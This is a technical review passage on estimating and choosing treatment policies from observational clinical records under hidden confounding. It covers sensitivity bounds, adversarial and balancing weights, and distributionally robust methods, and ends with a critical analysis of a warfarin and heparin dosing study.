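Swapping the weights gives the best case, 0.95. The limit of 4 is right here because the doctors' odds of treating were 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, while the odds estimated from the records are even for everyone. The range therefore includes the true value of 0.70.

| Γ | Allowed weights | Lowest value of "never treat" | Highest value |
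|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 1.67 to 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.25 to 5 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

Current care has a value of 0.70, so the claim that "never treat" is better fails at a Γ of about 2, well below the actual confounding. The same check would have prevented the harmful approval in the version where treatment raises survival by 0.10, because current care has a value of 0.75 there and the worst-case value of "never treat" falls below that once Γ exceeds about 1.5.

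These ranges are wider than they need to be. Half of the patients went untreated and 82% of them survived, so even if all the treated patients would have survived without treatment, the value of "never treat" could be at most 0.91, not 0.95. The calculation allows higher values because it lets the weights add up to any total. The true weights of the untreated patients must average 2, so that half of the patients represent all of them. With that constraint, the range at a Γ of 4 is 0.55 to 0.89, and the claim fails at a Γ of about 2.3 instead of 2.

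Neither range accounts for sampling error. An analyst can do so by recomputing both ends of the range on each bootstrap resample, an approach that Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya proposed in 2017.

### Choosing a policy under hidden confounding

Kallus and Zhou use the worst case to choose a policy as well as to evaluate one. They start from a baseline, such as the standard of care, and look for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over it. Their algorithm alternates between finding the weights that make the current policy look worst against the baseline and adjusting the policy to do better under those weights. If the baseline is among the policies the algorithm can choose, it can always return the baseline.

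They prove that, with high probability, the policy's true shortfall against the baseline is no greater than the worst-case estimate plus a margin that shrinks as the number of records grows. The proof requires the true weights to lie within the limits and every propensity to stay away from 0 and 1. Under those conditions, the chosen policy is very unlikely to be materially worse than the baseline when the sample is large.

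Kallus and Zhou first tested the method on simulated patients. Two standard methods that ignored the hidden cause learned policies that did worse than treating nobody. The robust policies beat treating nobody once Γ was large enough, and with a very large Γ they treated almost nobody. They performed best at a log Γ of 1.5 (a Γ of about 4.5), which Kallus and Zhou give as the true level. However, their printed formula for the treatment probabilities corresponds to a Γ of 1.5, so the best-performing Γ may be further from the true level than it appears.

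The second test used the International Stroke Trial, which allows a fair check because it randomised patients. Kallus and Zhou took 7,233 patients who had received either aspirin alone or aspirin with a high dose of the anticoagulant heparin. Adding heparin was harmful on average, on a score combining death, further strokes, side effects and recovery. The researchers created confounding in the training data by removing the heparin patients with the worst 10% of outcomes and the aspirin-only patients with the best 10%, which made heparin look better than it was.

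With a small Γ, the robust policies did about as well as ordinary weighting. With a Γ between about 1.35 and 1.65, they gave heparin to between 1% and 20% of patients, who tended to have a higher predicted risk of death on a score the algorithm had not used. Above about 2.5, they treated almost nobody. Kallus and Zhou conclude that the method treats the patients who stand to benefit, citing a review that did not rule out a benefit for the highest-risk patients. But that review found too little evidence on such patients, so the benefit remains a hypothesis. The useful range of Γ was also narrow, and a hidden cause as strong as the one in the severity example would have left no heparin policy to recommend.

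The worst case may be too pessimistic because it assumes that the hidden cause works against every patient. Kallus and Zhou therefore also tried a version with a budget that limits the total change in the weights. The budgeted version matched or beat the original in the simulation but did worse in the stroke data.

### One confounded decision in a sequence

When treatment involves many decisions, even weak confounding can ruin an estimate. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which a drug has no effect. Suppose half of all patients will survive regardless of treatment. At each step, clinicians give the drug to 52.3% of the future survivors and 47.7% of the others. After 18 steps, 84% of the patients who always received the drug survive, compared with 16% of those who never did. With enough records, the drug would therefore appear to greatly improve survival.

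Namkoong and colleagues' Γ limits the ratio between the odds of treatment for two patients with identical records but different hidden causes. In the drug example it is only 1.2. Kallus and Zhou's Γ instead compares a patient's true odds with the odds that the records suggest. In the hidden-severity example, the odds were 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, so Γ is 16 on Namkoong and colleagues' scale and 4 on Kallus and Zhou's.

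Since confounding at every decision makes the bounds almost useless, Namkoong and colleagues assume that it affects one known decision, such as the first antibiotic. For each treatment a at that decision, the method works as follows:

1. Take the patients who received a, and multiply their total rewards by the importance weights of all later decisions.
2. Predict this weighted reward from the patient's history, using a regression in which a prediction that is too high costs Γ times as much as one that is too low. This gives a pessimistic prediction.
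3. Use the recorded rewards for the patients who received a, and the pessimistic prediction for those who did not.
4. Average the results over the target policy's choices, with the usual weights for any earlier decisions.

In the severity example, the untreated half keeps its recorded survival of 0.82. With Γ = 16, the regression predicts that 22% of the treated half would have survived without treatment. The lower bound for "never treat" is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.52. A cruder bound divides every positive reward by Γ, which gives 0.82/16 = 0.05.

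Namkoong and colleagues tested both bounds on a sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient states and up to five decisions. They compared policies that differed only in whether patients received antibiotics at the start, and made the first decision depend on a hidden variable linked to recovery. With a true Γ of 2, standard estimates exaggerated the benefit of antibiotics. The new bounds, computed with the same Γ, still showed that giving antibiotics was better than withholding them, while the crude bounds were too wide to show which was better.

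They then raised the true Γ to 5, so that doctors gave antibiotics to 69% of one group and 31% of the other. The new bounds favoured antibiotics up to a Γ of 5.6, just above the true level, compared with 1.75 for the crude ones. Namkoong and colleagues call this tipping point the design sensitivity.

A second simulator, built from a randomised trial of speech therapies for children with autism, had treatment decisions in weeks 0 and 12. One plan gave children a speech-generating device throughout, and the other started them with a therapist and added the device if they progressed slowly. When the second plan was actually worse, standard estimates ranked it higher, but its lower bound at a Γ of 2 showed that confounding could explain the apparent advantage. When it was better, the method confirmed this up to a Γ of 4.2.

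Namkoong and colleagues adapted both simulators from earlier work so that only one decision was confounded and overlap was good. They report that estimation becomes difficult beyond about ten steps, but deciding every four hours for three days takes 18. Their approach is also hard to extend to several confounded decisions, because the optimisation problem becomes non-convex and may have many local solutions. Bruns-Smith and Zhou allow confounding at every decision, but only by memoryless confounders.

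### How anyone could choose Γ

Γ cannot be estimated from the records, because they are compatible with both no confounding and a great deal of it. Kallus and Zhou point out that it is impossible even to test whether a finite Γ exists. When nothing is known about the missing causes, they recommend setting Γ to infinity, but then no improvement can be guaranteed. There are several ways to narrow the choice of Γ.

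One way to choose Γ is to leave out a recorded variable, re-estimate the propensities, and see how much the odds of treatment change. If dropping age changes the odds by a factor of up to 1.5, an analyst who believes that no unrecorded cause affects treatment more than age does can set Γ to 1.5. In our example, dropping severity in a hospital that records it would change the odds by a factor of 4. This method assumes that the unrecorded causes are no stronger than the recorded one, which is doubtful where clinicians rely mainly on what they see at the bedside.

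Known treatment effects can set a minimum for Γ. If treatment cannot affect some outcome but the records show an association between the two, Γ must be large enough to explain it. Suppose specialists are certain that the treatment in the severity example does no harm. The estimated survival rates are 0.58 with treatment and 0.82 without it, and the ranges of possible rates first meet at a Γ of about 1.8, which is therefore the minimum. This minimum is valid but less than half the true value of 4. The same reasoning could set a minimum in Plečko and colleagues' analysis, where ventilation appeared to raise mortality.

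An analyst can also avoid choosing Γ by reporting the tipping point, the value of Γ at which the conclusion changes, much as an E-value does for the effect of a single treatment. Clinicians can then consider a more concrete question, such as whether something missing from the records could have doubled the odds of treatment. Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting the doctors who make the decisions. The tipping point is not the probability that the conclusion is right, and a value of 2 might be reassuring for a dose set by protocol but not for an emergency decision.

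### Searching for imbalance in the recorded features

Importance weights make the compared groups alike on average over many samples, but in any one sample they can leave large differences. In *Balanced Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Kallus (2018) chooses the weights to remove the differences directly, without estimating any propensities. The weights W solve

min over W of { max over f of [ (1/n) Σᵢ Wᵢ f(xᵢ, aᵢ) − (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) f(xᵢ, a) ]² + (λ/n²) Σᵢ Wᵢ² }

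The function f is a candidate for how outcomes depend on the features and treatment, and the square bracket is the bias the estimate would have if f were the true outcome function. The opponent searches a class of smooth functions for the one with the largest bias, and the last term penalises large weights. The result is a quadratic programme, a standard optimisation problem that software solves efficiently.

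Suppose half of 100 patients are over 65, and the policy gives everyone drug A. Clinicians assigned the drug by coin toss, and 30 younger and 20 older patients received it. With the true propensity of 0.5, each of them has a weight of 2, so they stand for 60 younger and 40 older patients. A test function equal to 1 for older patients and 0 for younger ones shows this imbalance, because its weighted total is 40 but its total over all 100 patients is 50. Weights of about 1.67 for the younger patients and 2.5 for the older ones bring both groups to 50.

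The method can also use patients whose treatment differed from the policy's choice. A 64-year-old who received the low dose provides some information about how a 65-year-old would respond to it, even if the policy would have given the 64-year-old a different dose. In Kallus's simulation with 100 patients and five treatments, the method gave about 91 patients a non-zero weight, while standard weighting did so for 14. Its typical error was 0.28, compared with 0.46 for the best standard weighted estimate. Adding an outcome model lowered the error to 0.25, compared with 0.43 for the best standard doubly robust estimate. The simulation covers only one arrangement of patients, so it does not show how large the gain would be in clinical records.

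Kallus proves that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the true outcome function belongs to the class that the opponent searches. The proof assumes overlap and no hidden confounding. The severity example has no recorded features, so no test function can reveal a difference between the groups. The method therefore gives every untreated patient the same weight and returns 0.82.

### Neural networks as opponents

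Neural networks can replace the smooth functions. Atan, Zame and van der Schaar (2018), in *Learning Optimal Policies from Observational Data*, train one network to compress each patient's features into a representation and another to choose a treatment from it. A third network, the opponent, learns to tell whether the treatment paired with a representation is the recorded one or one drawn at random, as in a randomized trial. The first network learns representations that make this difficult while still supporting good treatment choices.

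They give a lower bound on a policy's value. For outcomes between 0 and 1 it is

V(π) ≥ V_S(π) − k × d

Here V_S is the estimate that treats the records as if they came from a randomised trial, k is the number of treatments, and d measures how easily the recorded pairs can be told apart from the randomised ones. Further terms in the bound allow for sampling error. The bound is often too loose to use directly. For example, with five treatments and a d of 0.1, it subtracts 0.5 from the estimate.

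The bound also fails if the representation drops a confounder. Suppose the records in the severity example did include severity, but the network discarded it. Half of all patients received treatment, so the recorded treatments would look random and d would be zero. The bound would then put the value of "never treat" at 0.82 or more, when the true value is 0.70. Because severity predicts survival, training the network to predict survival favors keeping it, but the penalty for distinguishable groups favors discarding it.

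Atan and colleagues tested the method on records of 10,000 breast cancer patients, with simulated treatment choices and outcomes derived from published studies. Their policy missed the best chemotherapy regimen for 29.2% of test patients, compared with 39.4% for POEM, an earlier method that uses inverse propensity weights and penalises variance. Without the opponent, the same networks missed it for 32.1%, so most of the improvement over POEM came from other differences, such as using flexible networks instead of a linear policy. The opponent helped more when the simulated clinicians' choices depended more strongly on the patients' features.

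Wu and Wang (2018), in *Variance Regularized Counterfactual Risk Minimization via Variational Divergence Minimization*, use an opponent to keep a learned policy close to the behaviour policy. They penalise the divergence

d(π, b) = E[ Σₐ π(a | x)² / b(a | x) ]

which equals the average squared importance weight. The learned policy maximises the IPS estimate minus λ√(d/n), so it can depart from usual practice only where the estimated gain is worth the extra variance. One network proposes treatments, and an opponent learns to distinguish them from the recorded ones. The opponent's success gives a lower bound on the divergence, so a poorly trained opponent makes the policy look safer than it is.

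Bakker, Gupta and Oosterhuis (2024), in *A Simpler Alternative to Variational Regularized Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, could not reproduce the published gains. They found that the published code leaked information between two separate training steps by reusing one optimiser for both, and omitted the method's stopping threshold. When they trained a policy only to imitate the behaviour policy, the adversarial version failed to match it on any of their simulated datasets, even with more data. Computing the divergence directly from the propensities worked much better. In a full test with 25 possible actions, the adversarial method did significantly worse than the behaviour policy, while the direct version did about as well as plain IPS.

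Another advantage of the direct calculation is that it sums over every treatment the policy might choose, whether or not the sample contains it. In the earlier example, where doctors gave a drug to only 1% of frail patients, the divergence is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8. Dividing the 1,000 patients by this gives about 85 effective patients. Samples that happened to include no treated frail patient gave a misleading 450. The direct calculation requires trustworthy propensities, and an adversarial estimate would be more useful to an analyst who had none, but Wu and Wang's objective also needs propensities for its IPS term.

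*Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial networks to imitate doctors selectively, drawing on records of 19,711 courses of sepsis treatment and 7,234 of diabetes treatment. A rule first marks recorded treatments that had immediate bad effects when better options were available. One network then learns to distinguish the policy's choices from the remaining recorded treatments, while a second rewards the policy for avoiding the marked ones. The resulting rankings define a reward for further learning. The reported sepsis mortality, estimated from retrospective records, was 19.6% lower than that of the best competing method. The networks compare only recorded states and treatments, so the method does not protect against hidden causes.

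### Weights that pass every test

For long sequences, the product of importance ratios can reach hundreds of thousands. An analyst can avoid the product by using a single weight for each combination of state and treatment:

w(s, a) = (how often the combination occurs under the target policy) / (how often it occurs in the records)

If the two policies lead patients to similar states, this weight remains small however long the stay. Nobody has observed patients under the target policy, so *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Uehara, Huang and Jiang, 2019) finds the weights from how patients move between states. After correct weighting, the number of patients in each state must equal the number who started there plus the number who arrived from earlier steps.

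For example, suppose patients are either stable or critical at each step. Treated patients have a 20% chance of being critical at the next step, and untreated patients have a 60% chance, whatever their current state. Clinicians treat half of the patients in each state, so over the long run 40% are critical. The target policy treats everyone, so 20% would be critical.

Weighting only for the treatment gives every treated step a weight of 2. The weighted share of critical patients is then 40% at the current step but 20% at the next one. In the long run the two shares should be equal, so a test function that equals 1 for critical patients detects the error. The correct weights are 1 for treated critical patients and 2.67 for treated stable ones, which make both shares 20%. If each stable step earns a reward of 1, the first set of weights estimates an average reward of 0.6, the same as under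 current care, and the second gives the true 0.8.

In general, the opponent looks for the test function f that makes the following quantity furthest from zero:

L(w, f) = E[ w(s, a) (γ f(s′, π) − f(s, a)) ] + (1 − γ) E₀[ f(s₀, π) ]

Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor (not the Γ above), f(s, π) is the average of f over the policy's treatments, and E₀ averages over starting states. The method chooses the weights that make the largest violation as small as possible, then averages w(s, a) × r over the records. When f is the policy's true Q-function, L equals the error in the estimated value, so if the opponent's class contains Q, the error cannot exceed the largest violation the opponent finds.

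That guarantee requires a bounded weight, a form of overlap, and a class of test functions that includes the true Q, which is unknown. A larger class is more likely to contain the true Q but needs more data. Uehara and colleagues show that if the class contains only the true Q, even giving every record the same weight can produce the right answer. They also show that if the class contains every function of the patient's full history, the method returns the product of ratios it was meant to replace.

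They also swap the roles, learning Q while the opponent searches over weights, and combine both results in a doubly robust estimate. Neither part needs the propensities, which the original form of importance sampling requires. When there is only one decision, the weighting method becomes a form of the balancing that Kallus uses.

Uehara and colleagues tested the estimators on two standard problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a simulated taxi, so their results do not show how well the methods work on patients. They caution that methods with explicit importance weights may be better when data are scarce. Namkoong and colleagues object that methods based on long-run state frequencies do not suit short courses of treatment. *Minimax Weight Learning for Absorbing MDPs* (2023) extends the approach to processes that end in a final state, as an intensive-care stay ends in death or discharge.

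The opponent cannot detect hidden confounding because its test functions use only recorded states and treatments. The earlier records, in which patients' severity changed at random every four hours, would pass every such test even though they overstate the value of "never treat".

### When the next hospital's patients differ

Distributionally robust evaluation asks how a policy would do if its future patients differed from those in the records. The analyst sets a distance δ, and the opponent picks the worst population Q within that distance of the recorded population P:

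V_robust(π) = min E_Q[R(π)], over all Q with D(Q, P) ≤ δ

A common measure of distance D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the populations are identical. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) introduced a general version of the worst-case method for evaluating and learning policies from records. Worst-case methods can also guard against chance variation in the records. According to *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, the variance penalty in methods like POEM is a special case of the same worst-case problem.

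The worst case depends heavily on what the opponent may change. Suppose the records include severity, so that the analyst correctly values "never treat" at 0.70, and the next hospital has 80% severe patients instead of 50%. The distance between the two mixes is 0.19. If the opponent may change only the mix, the worst case within that distance is 0.58, which is the value at the next hospital. If it may also change survival within each severity group, the worst case drops to 0.40. Allowing for unlikely changes can therefore make a good policy look unacceptable.

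*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) distinguishes a change in the patients' features from a change in how outcomes depend on them. New nursing practices or a new drug formulation would cause the second kind of change. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) addresses changes in the features with an outcome model that is robust to them, and uses that model in both direct and doubly robust estimates. It leaves sequences of decisions to future work.

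These methods share the weaknesses of the estimators they build on. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2022) notes that the earlier approach relied on inverse propensity weights and became less accurate when the propensities had to be estimated flexibly. A doubly robust correction does not carry over directly, because the quantity of interest is a worst case rather than an average. The paper derives a doubly robust estimator for the worst case that is as precise as possible in large samples, provided the fitted models improve fast enough as records accumulate.

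Choosing δ is easier than choosing Γ in one respect. A group of hospitals can use past differences between its sites and years as a guide to δ, but it cannot measure the strength of a hidden cause from ordinary records, however many it has. Past differences may still understate the change that a new policy itself causes.

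## Choosing a first dose of warfarin or heparin: a test of both methods

Wu and colleagues (2024) used both resampling and an adversary to address the same weakness, the reliance on estimated propensities. They tested the methods on choosing a first anticoagulant dose, using warfarin records, for which they knew the dose that had suited each patient, and heparin records, for which they did not. An earlier version of the work appears in co-author Choudhary's 2020 master's thesis, *Robust Counterfactual Learning for Clinical Decision-Making Using Electronic Health Records*, which sets out the algorithms step by step and includes some figures missing from the article.

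### Ten estimates of one propensity

Because equally accurate networks can disagree about a patient's propensity, Wu and colleagues train ten networks instead of one. Each starts from different random settings and learns from a different resample of the records. They then combine the ten in one of two ways:

w_avg = π / [(1/M) Σₘ bₘ]

w_inv = (1/M) Σₘ (π / bₘ)

M is the number of networks and bₘ is network m's estimated propensity for the recorded treatment. The first formula averages the propensities and then divides by the average, while the second divides by each propensity and then averages the weights. Either weight is then used in IPS or SNIPS.

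Suppose two networks estimate a patient's propensity for a treatment as 0.02 and 0.20, and the target policy always chooses that treatment. The average propensity is 0.11, so w_avg is 9.1. The separate weights are 50 and 5, so w_inv is 27.5. Averaging the weights never gives a smaller result than averaging the propensities, and one very low estimate can make it much larger. If nine networks give 0.20 and the tenth gives 0.002, w_avg is 5.5 and w_inv is 54.5.

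If the networks' errors scatter evenly around the true propensity, w_avg approaches the correct weight as the number of networks grows, but w_inv stays too high. For example, if the true propensity is 0.11 and each network is equally likely to estimate 0.02 or 0.20, w_inv approaches 27.5, while the correct weight is about 9.1. If the true propensity is instead 0.02 and the estimates are the same, the correct weight is 50 and both formulas give too low a weight.

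Wu and colleagues justify w_avg by linking it to the balance heuristic, a technique from computer graphics for combining samples from several distributions. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes a direct counterpart in off-policy evaluation: in 2017, Agarwal and colleagues proposed averaging the propensities for records that several logging policies had produced. If two hospitals contribute equal numbers of similar patients, and one gives a dose to 2% of them and the other to 20%, the pooled propensity is 0.11 and the weight of 9.1 is exact. Wu and colleagues have one group of clinicians and ten estimates of its policy, so this justification does not apply to their method.

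They are also meant to give a confidence interval. Choudhary's pseudocode computes this as the mean and standard deviation of the estimates from the resamples. Even if the estimates were unbiased and normally distributed, a range of one standard deviation either side of the mean would contain the truth only about 68% of the time, and ten resamples are too few to locate a 2.5th percentile. Wu and colleagues suggest that physicians could prefer policies with narrower intervals, which is risky because the networks may produce similar propensities that are all wrong.

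### An adversary that changes the propensities

The adversarial method trains a single propensity network against the policy. The policy network tries to raise the estimated reward. The propensity network tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

(1/n) Σᵢ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) rᵢ / q(aᵢ | xᵢ) − λ (1/n) Σᵢ log q(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here q is the propensity that the network assigns to the recorded treatment. The first term is the IPS estimate. The second is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network assigns high probabilities to the treatments clinicians chose, and λ is its weight. Wu and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.5 to 2 and chose 1. They first trained the propensity network alone for four passes through the data, then trained the two networks in turn for 100 passes.

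The two terms look like opposing forces, one distorting the propensities and the other holding them to the records. For any single patient whose reward is 0 or 1, however, they push the same way. A small increase in q changes that patient's contribution at the rate

−π r / q² − λ / q

Neither part can be positive, so both push q upward. After a success, a higher q lowers the estimate by shrinking the weight, and it also fits the recorded choice better. After a failure, the first part is zero, so only the second pushes q upward. Other patients limit how far q rises, because the probabilities of all the doses must add up to 1. Raising the propensity of the medium dose therefore lowers the propensities of the other doses for everyone with similar features.

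Suppose clinicians give 20% of a large group of identical patients the medium dose and the other 80% the low dose. Both doses succeed 60% of the time, so "always medium" and "always low" each have a true value of 0.6. For "always medium", the adversary with λ = 1 raises the propensity of the medium dose from 0.20 to 0.39, and the estimate falls to 0.31. For "always low", it raises the propensity of the low dose only from 0.80 to 0.87, and the estimate is 0.55. The method therefore lowers the estimate most for the policy that departs furthest from usual practice. The size of the reduction depends on λ. With λ = 10, the estimate for "always medium" would be 0.50.

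Negative rewards reverse the first push. Suppose the analyst scores a success as 0 and a failure as −1. Each patient whose treatment failed then contributes −π/q to the estimate, so the adversary can lower the estimate by shrinking q, which makes failed treatments look rare. As q approaches zero, this gain grows faster than the penalty for a poor fit, so there is no finite worst case unless something else limits the network. Recoding the outcomes therefore turns a finite worst case into an infinite one, even though the patients are the same.

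Wu and colleagues take the idea of treating a fitted model with scepticism from *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*. In that method, the opponent picks a distribution of records within a stated distance of the observed one. For 95% confidence, the distance is 3.84 divided by the number of records, or 0.0038 for 1,000 patients. For any fixed policy, the chance that the worst case is at least as bad as the truth reaches 95% or more as the records accumulate. Wu and colleagues do not state such a distance. Any given λ corresponds to a limit on how badly the propensity network may fit, but that limit changes with the policy and the data, and they do not calculate it. Their worst-case estimate is therefore not a lower bound at any stated confidence level.

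### Turning labelled data into logged choices

To build test records whose true policy value is known, researchers often start from a labelled dataset, in which every record comes with its correct answer. They proceed as follows:

1. Let a simulated prescriber choose an answer for each record, with probabilities that depend on the record's features.
2. Give a reward of 1 if the choice matches the correct answer and 0 if it does not.
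3. Hide the correct answer, and keep the features, the choice and the reward.

The converted data have the same form as a clinical record, but researchers can look up how often any policy would have been right. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) calls this the standard conversion and credits it to Beygelzimer and Langford (2009). In the 2025 paper's tests with imperfect propensities, the researchers divide the true values by random noise, which lets them control the size of the error. Wu and colleagues instead use networks to estimate the propensities from the logged choices, which is closer to a hospital analyst's situation.

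The tests use two non-clinical datasets, Optdigits (handwritten digits 0 to 9) and Letter (the 26 letters of the alphabet), as well as the warfarin data. The warfarin records contain each patient's demographic, physiological and genetic features and the weekly dose that eventually suited the patient. A low dose is below 21 mg a week, a medium dose is 21 to 49 mg and a high dose is above 49 mg. A second version divides the doses into five levels. The reward is 1 when the prescriber picks the right level. Giving a high dose to a patient who needs a low one, which risks serious bleeding, earns the same reward as giving that patient a medium dose. The reward only compares one dose with another and doesn't use measured clotting times.

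Two simulated prescribers produced the warfarin choices. "LR" is a logistic regression fitted to 5% of the training data, with random noise added to its coefficients. "PHARMA" tosses a coin for each patient to choose between two published dosing formulas, one that uses only clinical features and one that also uses genetic features. *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009) derived both formulas from the records of 4,043 patients.

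The PHARMA prescriber violates the overlap condition by construction. Each of its two formulas gives exactly one dose for each patient, so a dose has a propensity of 1 if both formulas give it, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Every patient therefore has at least one dose that could never appear in the records when there are three dose levels, and at least three when there are five. Wu and colleagues write that they assume overlap throughout.

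Suppose both formulas recommend the medium dose for a patient who needs the low one, and the target policy correctly chooses low. The true reward is 1. IPS counts the patient as 0 because the recorded dose never matches the policy's, and SNIPS leaves the patient out of the average. Training more networks cannot supply the missing outcomes. The same problem arises in ranking, where a system chooses the order of items to show a user. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports severe bias in existing methods when the logging policy involves no chance. A prescriber who followed the formulas 80% of the time and otherwise picked any dose at random would have restored overlap and kept the test close to clinical practice.

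The accuracy of an off-policy estimate can depend as much on who prescribed the recorded doses as on the estimator. In an example from *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), 1,000 records from a well-chosen logging policy gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 records from a policy that chose uniformly at random. The warfarin results therefore apply to two particular prescribers, and records from real clinicians may be easier or harder to learn from.

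### How close the estimates came

Each of 20 runs used a random 70% of the logged records. The target policy was a logistic regression trained on the whole labelled dataset, and its accuracy served as the true value. Wu and colleagues compared the true propensities, the propensities from one network, and the average propensities from ten networks. The table gives the average error with each over the runs, plus or minus the standard deviation.

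| Records | SNIPS, true propensities | SNIPS, one network | SNIPS, ten networks | IPS, true propensities | IPS, one network | IPS, ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optdigits | 2.6 ± 0.4 | 38.7 ± 25.2 | 1.0 ± 0.2 | 4.7 ± 0.6 | 29.1 ± 11.9 | 3.5 ± 0.4 |
| Letter | 21.7 ± 0.7 | 14.3 ± 0.8 | 12.4 ± 0.3 | 22.9 ± 0.5 | 2.0 ± 1.5 | 3.9 ± 0.9 |
| Warfarin, LR, 3 doses | 6.9 ± 0.9 | 15.6 ± 18.7 | 7.8 ± 0.8 | 28.3 ± 1.1 | 47.6 ± 0.9 | 47.8 ± 0.8 |
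| Warfarin, LR, 5 doses | 10.0 ± 0.6 | 11.6 ± 6.7 | 10.1 ± 0.9 | 41.7 ± 0.9 | 66.4 ± 38.0 | 62.8 ± 1.0 |
| Warfarin, PHARMA, 3 doses | 20.6 ± 3.2 | 20.9 ± 18.7 | 15.3 ± 1.1 | 16.5 ± 1.8 | 13.7 ± 9.1 | 20.7 ± 1.2 |
| Warfarin, PHARMA, 5 doses | 11.5 ± 1.3 | 12.8 ± 5.0 | 12.5 ± 1.1 | 11.4 ± 2.7 | 14.3 ± 6.2 | 19.7 ± 2.6 |

The study's best evidence comes from SNIPS, where ten networks had a lower average error than one in all six rows and the results varied much less from run to run. A single network's estimate depended heavily on its random start and on the particular records it was trained on, and averaging removed most of that variation. Wu and colleagues found that five networks were enough, so the remedy takes little computation.

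According to the abstract, the method cuts the variance of policy evaluation by 30% and its error rate by 25%. The error figure matches the total error across the four warfarin rows for SNIPS, which falls from 60.9 with one network to 45.7 with ten. Most of that reduction comes from the two versions with three doses. With five doses and the PHARMA prescriber, the error falls by only 2%. The variance figure is harder to trace, because the standard deviations in those rows fall by 78% to 96%.

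With IPS, however, averaging the propensities of ten networks made the warfarin estimates slightly worse overall, raising the total error from 142.0 with one network to 151.0. Ten networks were worse than one in both PHARMA rows and on Letter, and no better with LR and three doses. Wu and colleagues nevertheless set the ten-network warfarin figures in bold, apparently because they vary less. Averaging the weights instead of the propensities lowered the IPS total to 131.0, but for SNIPS it did worse than averaging the propensities, with a total of 49.4.

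The smaller spread could also mislead an analyst. With the LR prescriber and three doses, IPS with ten networks missed the truth by 47.8 ± 0.8, almost the same amount in every run. An interval about as wide as that spread would almost never contain the true value. Wu and colleagues knew the true value in all these runs but do not report how often their intervals contained it.

The results with the true propensities also suggest a constant bias. When overlap holds, IPS with the true propensities is right on average, so its errors should fall on both sides of zero and vary in size. If they followed a bell curve centred on zero, the standard deviation of their absolute values would be about three-quarters of the mean. With the LR prescriber and three doses, the reported figure is 28.3 ± 1.1, a much smaller spread. Wu and colleagues do not explain it. The weights may have used the target policy's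 probabilities, while the true value counted only its top choice. Or the prescriber may have given some doses such small probabilities that they hardly ever appeared in the records. In either case, a wrong propensity model can score well by cancelling the bias, which may be why one network beat the true propensities so easily on Letter (2.0 against 22.9).

The size of the errors is also uncertain because the article describes them inconsistently. The text refers to root mean squared error, but the formula beside it has no square root, and the table captions use the label "mean average error". If the figures are average absolute errors in percentage points, a value of 20 means that the estimate was off by 20 points on average. If they are mean squared errors, it was typically off by about 4.5 points, and a 25% reduction in the figure would reduce the typical error by only about 13%.

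Wu and colleagues also tried Bayesian neural networks, which store a probability distribution for each weight, so an analyst can draw many networks from one trained model. With IPS and a single drawn network, the average error for the LR prescriber was 228.6 with three doses and 824.6 with five. Averaging the propensities of ten such networks reduced these errors to 43.6 and 48.0. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random part of a trained network at each prediction, reduced them further, to 12.5 and 17.8. A few extreme importance weights probably cause the largest errors, since Choudhary's thesis gives 1,504 instead of 228.6 for the same test. Wu and colleagues conclude in their results section that ordinary networks reduce variance more than Bayesian ones, but they conclude the opposite in their discussion. The table for SNIPS supports the results section.

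### Did better estimates lead to better doses?

Wu and colleagues then used the same methods to learn dosing policies. In each of ten runs, they trained on 70% of the patients and tested on the rest. For warfarin, the reward is the share of test patients who would have received the right dose level. In this table, "ten networks" refers to averaged weights, which did better than averaged propensities on heparin and with the LR prescriber under IPS.

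| Records | IPS, one network | IPS, ten networks | IPS, adversary | SNIPS, one network | SNIPS, ten networks | SNIPS, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, LR, 3 doses | 0.493 | 0.506 | 0.515 | 0.602 | 0.608 | 0.597 |
| Warfarin, LR, 5 doses | 0.457 | 0.469 | 0.471 | 0.522 | 0.525 | 0.532 |
| Warfarin, PHARMA, 3 doses | 0.656 | 0.610 | 0.657 | 0.657 | 0.646 | 0.672 |
| Warfarin, PHARMA, 5 doses | 0.596 | 0.516 | 0.626 | 0.602 | 0.588 | 0.628 |
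| Heparin | 0.295 | 0.317 | 0.306 | 0.321 | 0.337 | 0.325 |

If the 1% to 3% gain in reward reported in the abstract means percentage points, it fits the adversary's results in six of the eight warfarin comparisons. In the other two, reward rose by 0.1 points and fell by 0.5 with the adversary. The gain of 3.0 points for PHARMA with five doses and IPS is large compared with the standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.2 points, so it is probably real.

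The ensemble helped a little with the LR prescriber but hurt with PHARMA, where it lowered IPS's result by 4.6 points with three doses and 8.0 with five. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this in their results section but write in their discussion that bootstrapping helps particularly with PHARMA. Their explanation is that the PHARMA prescriber mostly chooses the medium dose, while the ensemble produces a more balanced policy. The share of patients who would have received the dose they needed rose from 14% to 29% among those who needed a high dose and fell from 80% to 65% among those who needed a medium one. The most dangerous errors also became more common. Patients who needed a low dose would have received a high one 4% of the time instead of 2%, and patients who needed a high dose would have received a low one 5% of the time instead of 3%. A reward that scored near misses more leniently could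 show whether the balanced policy is better or worse for patients.

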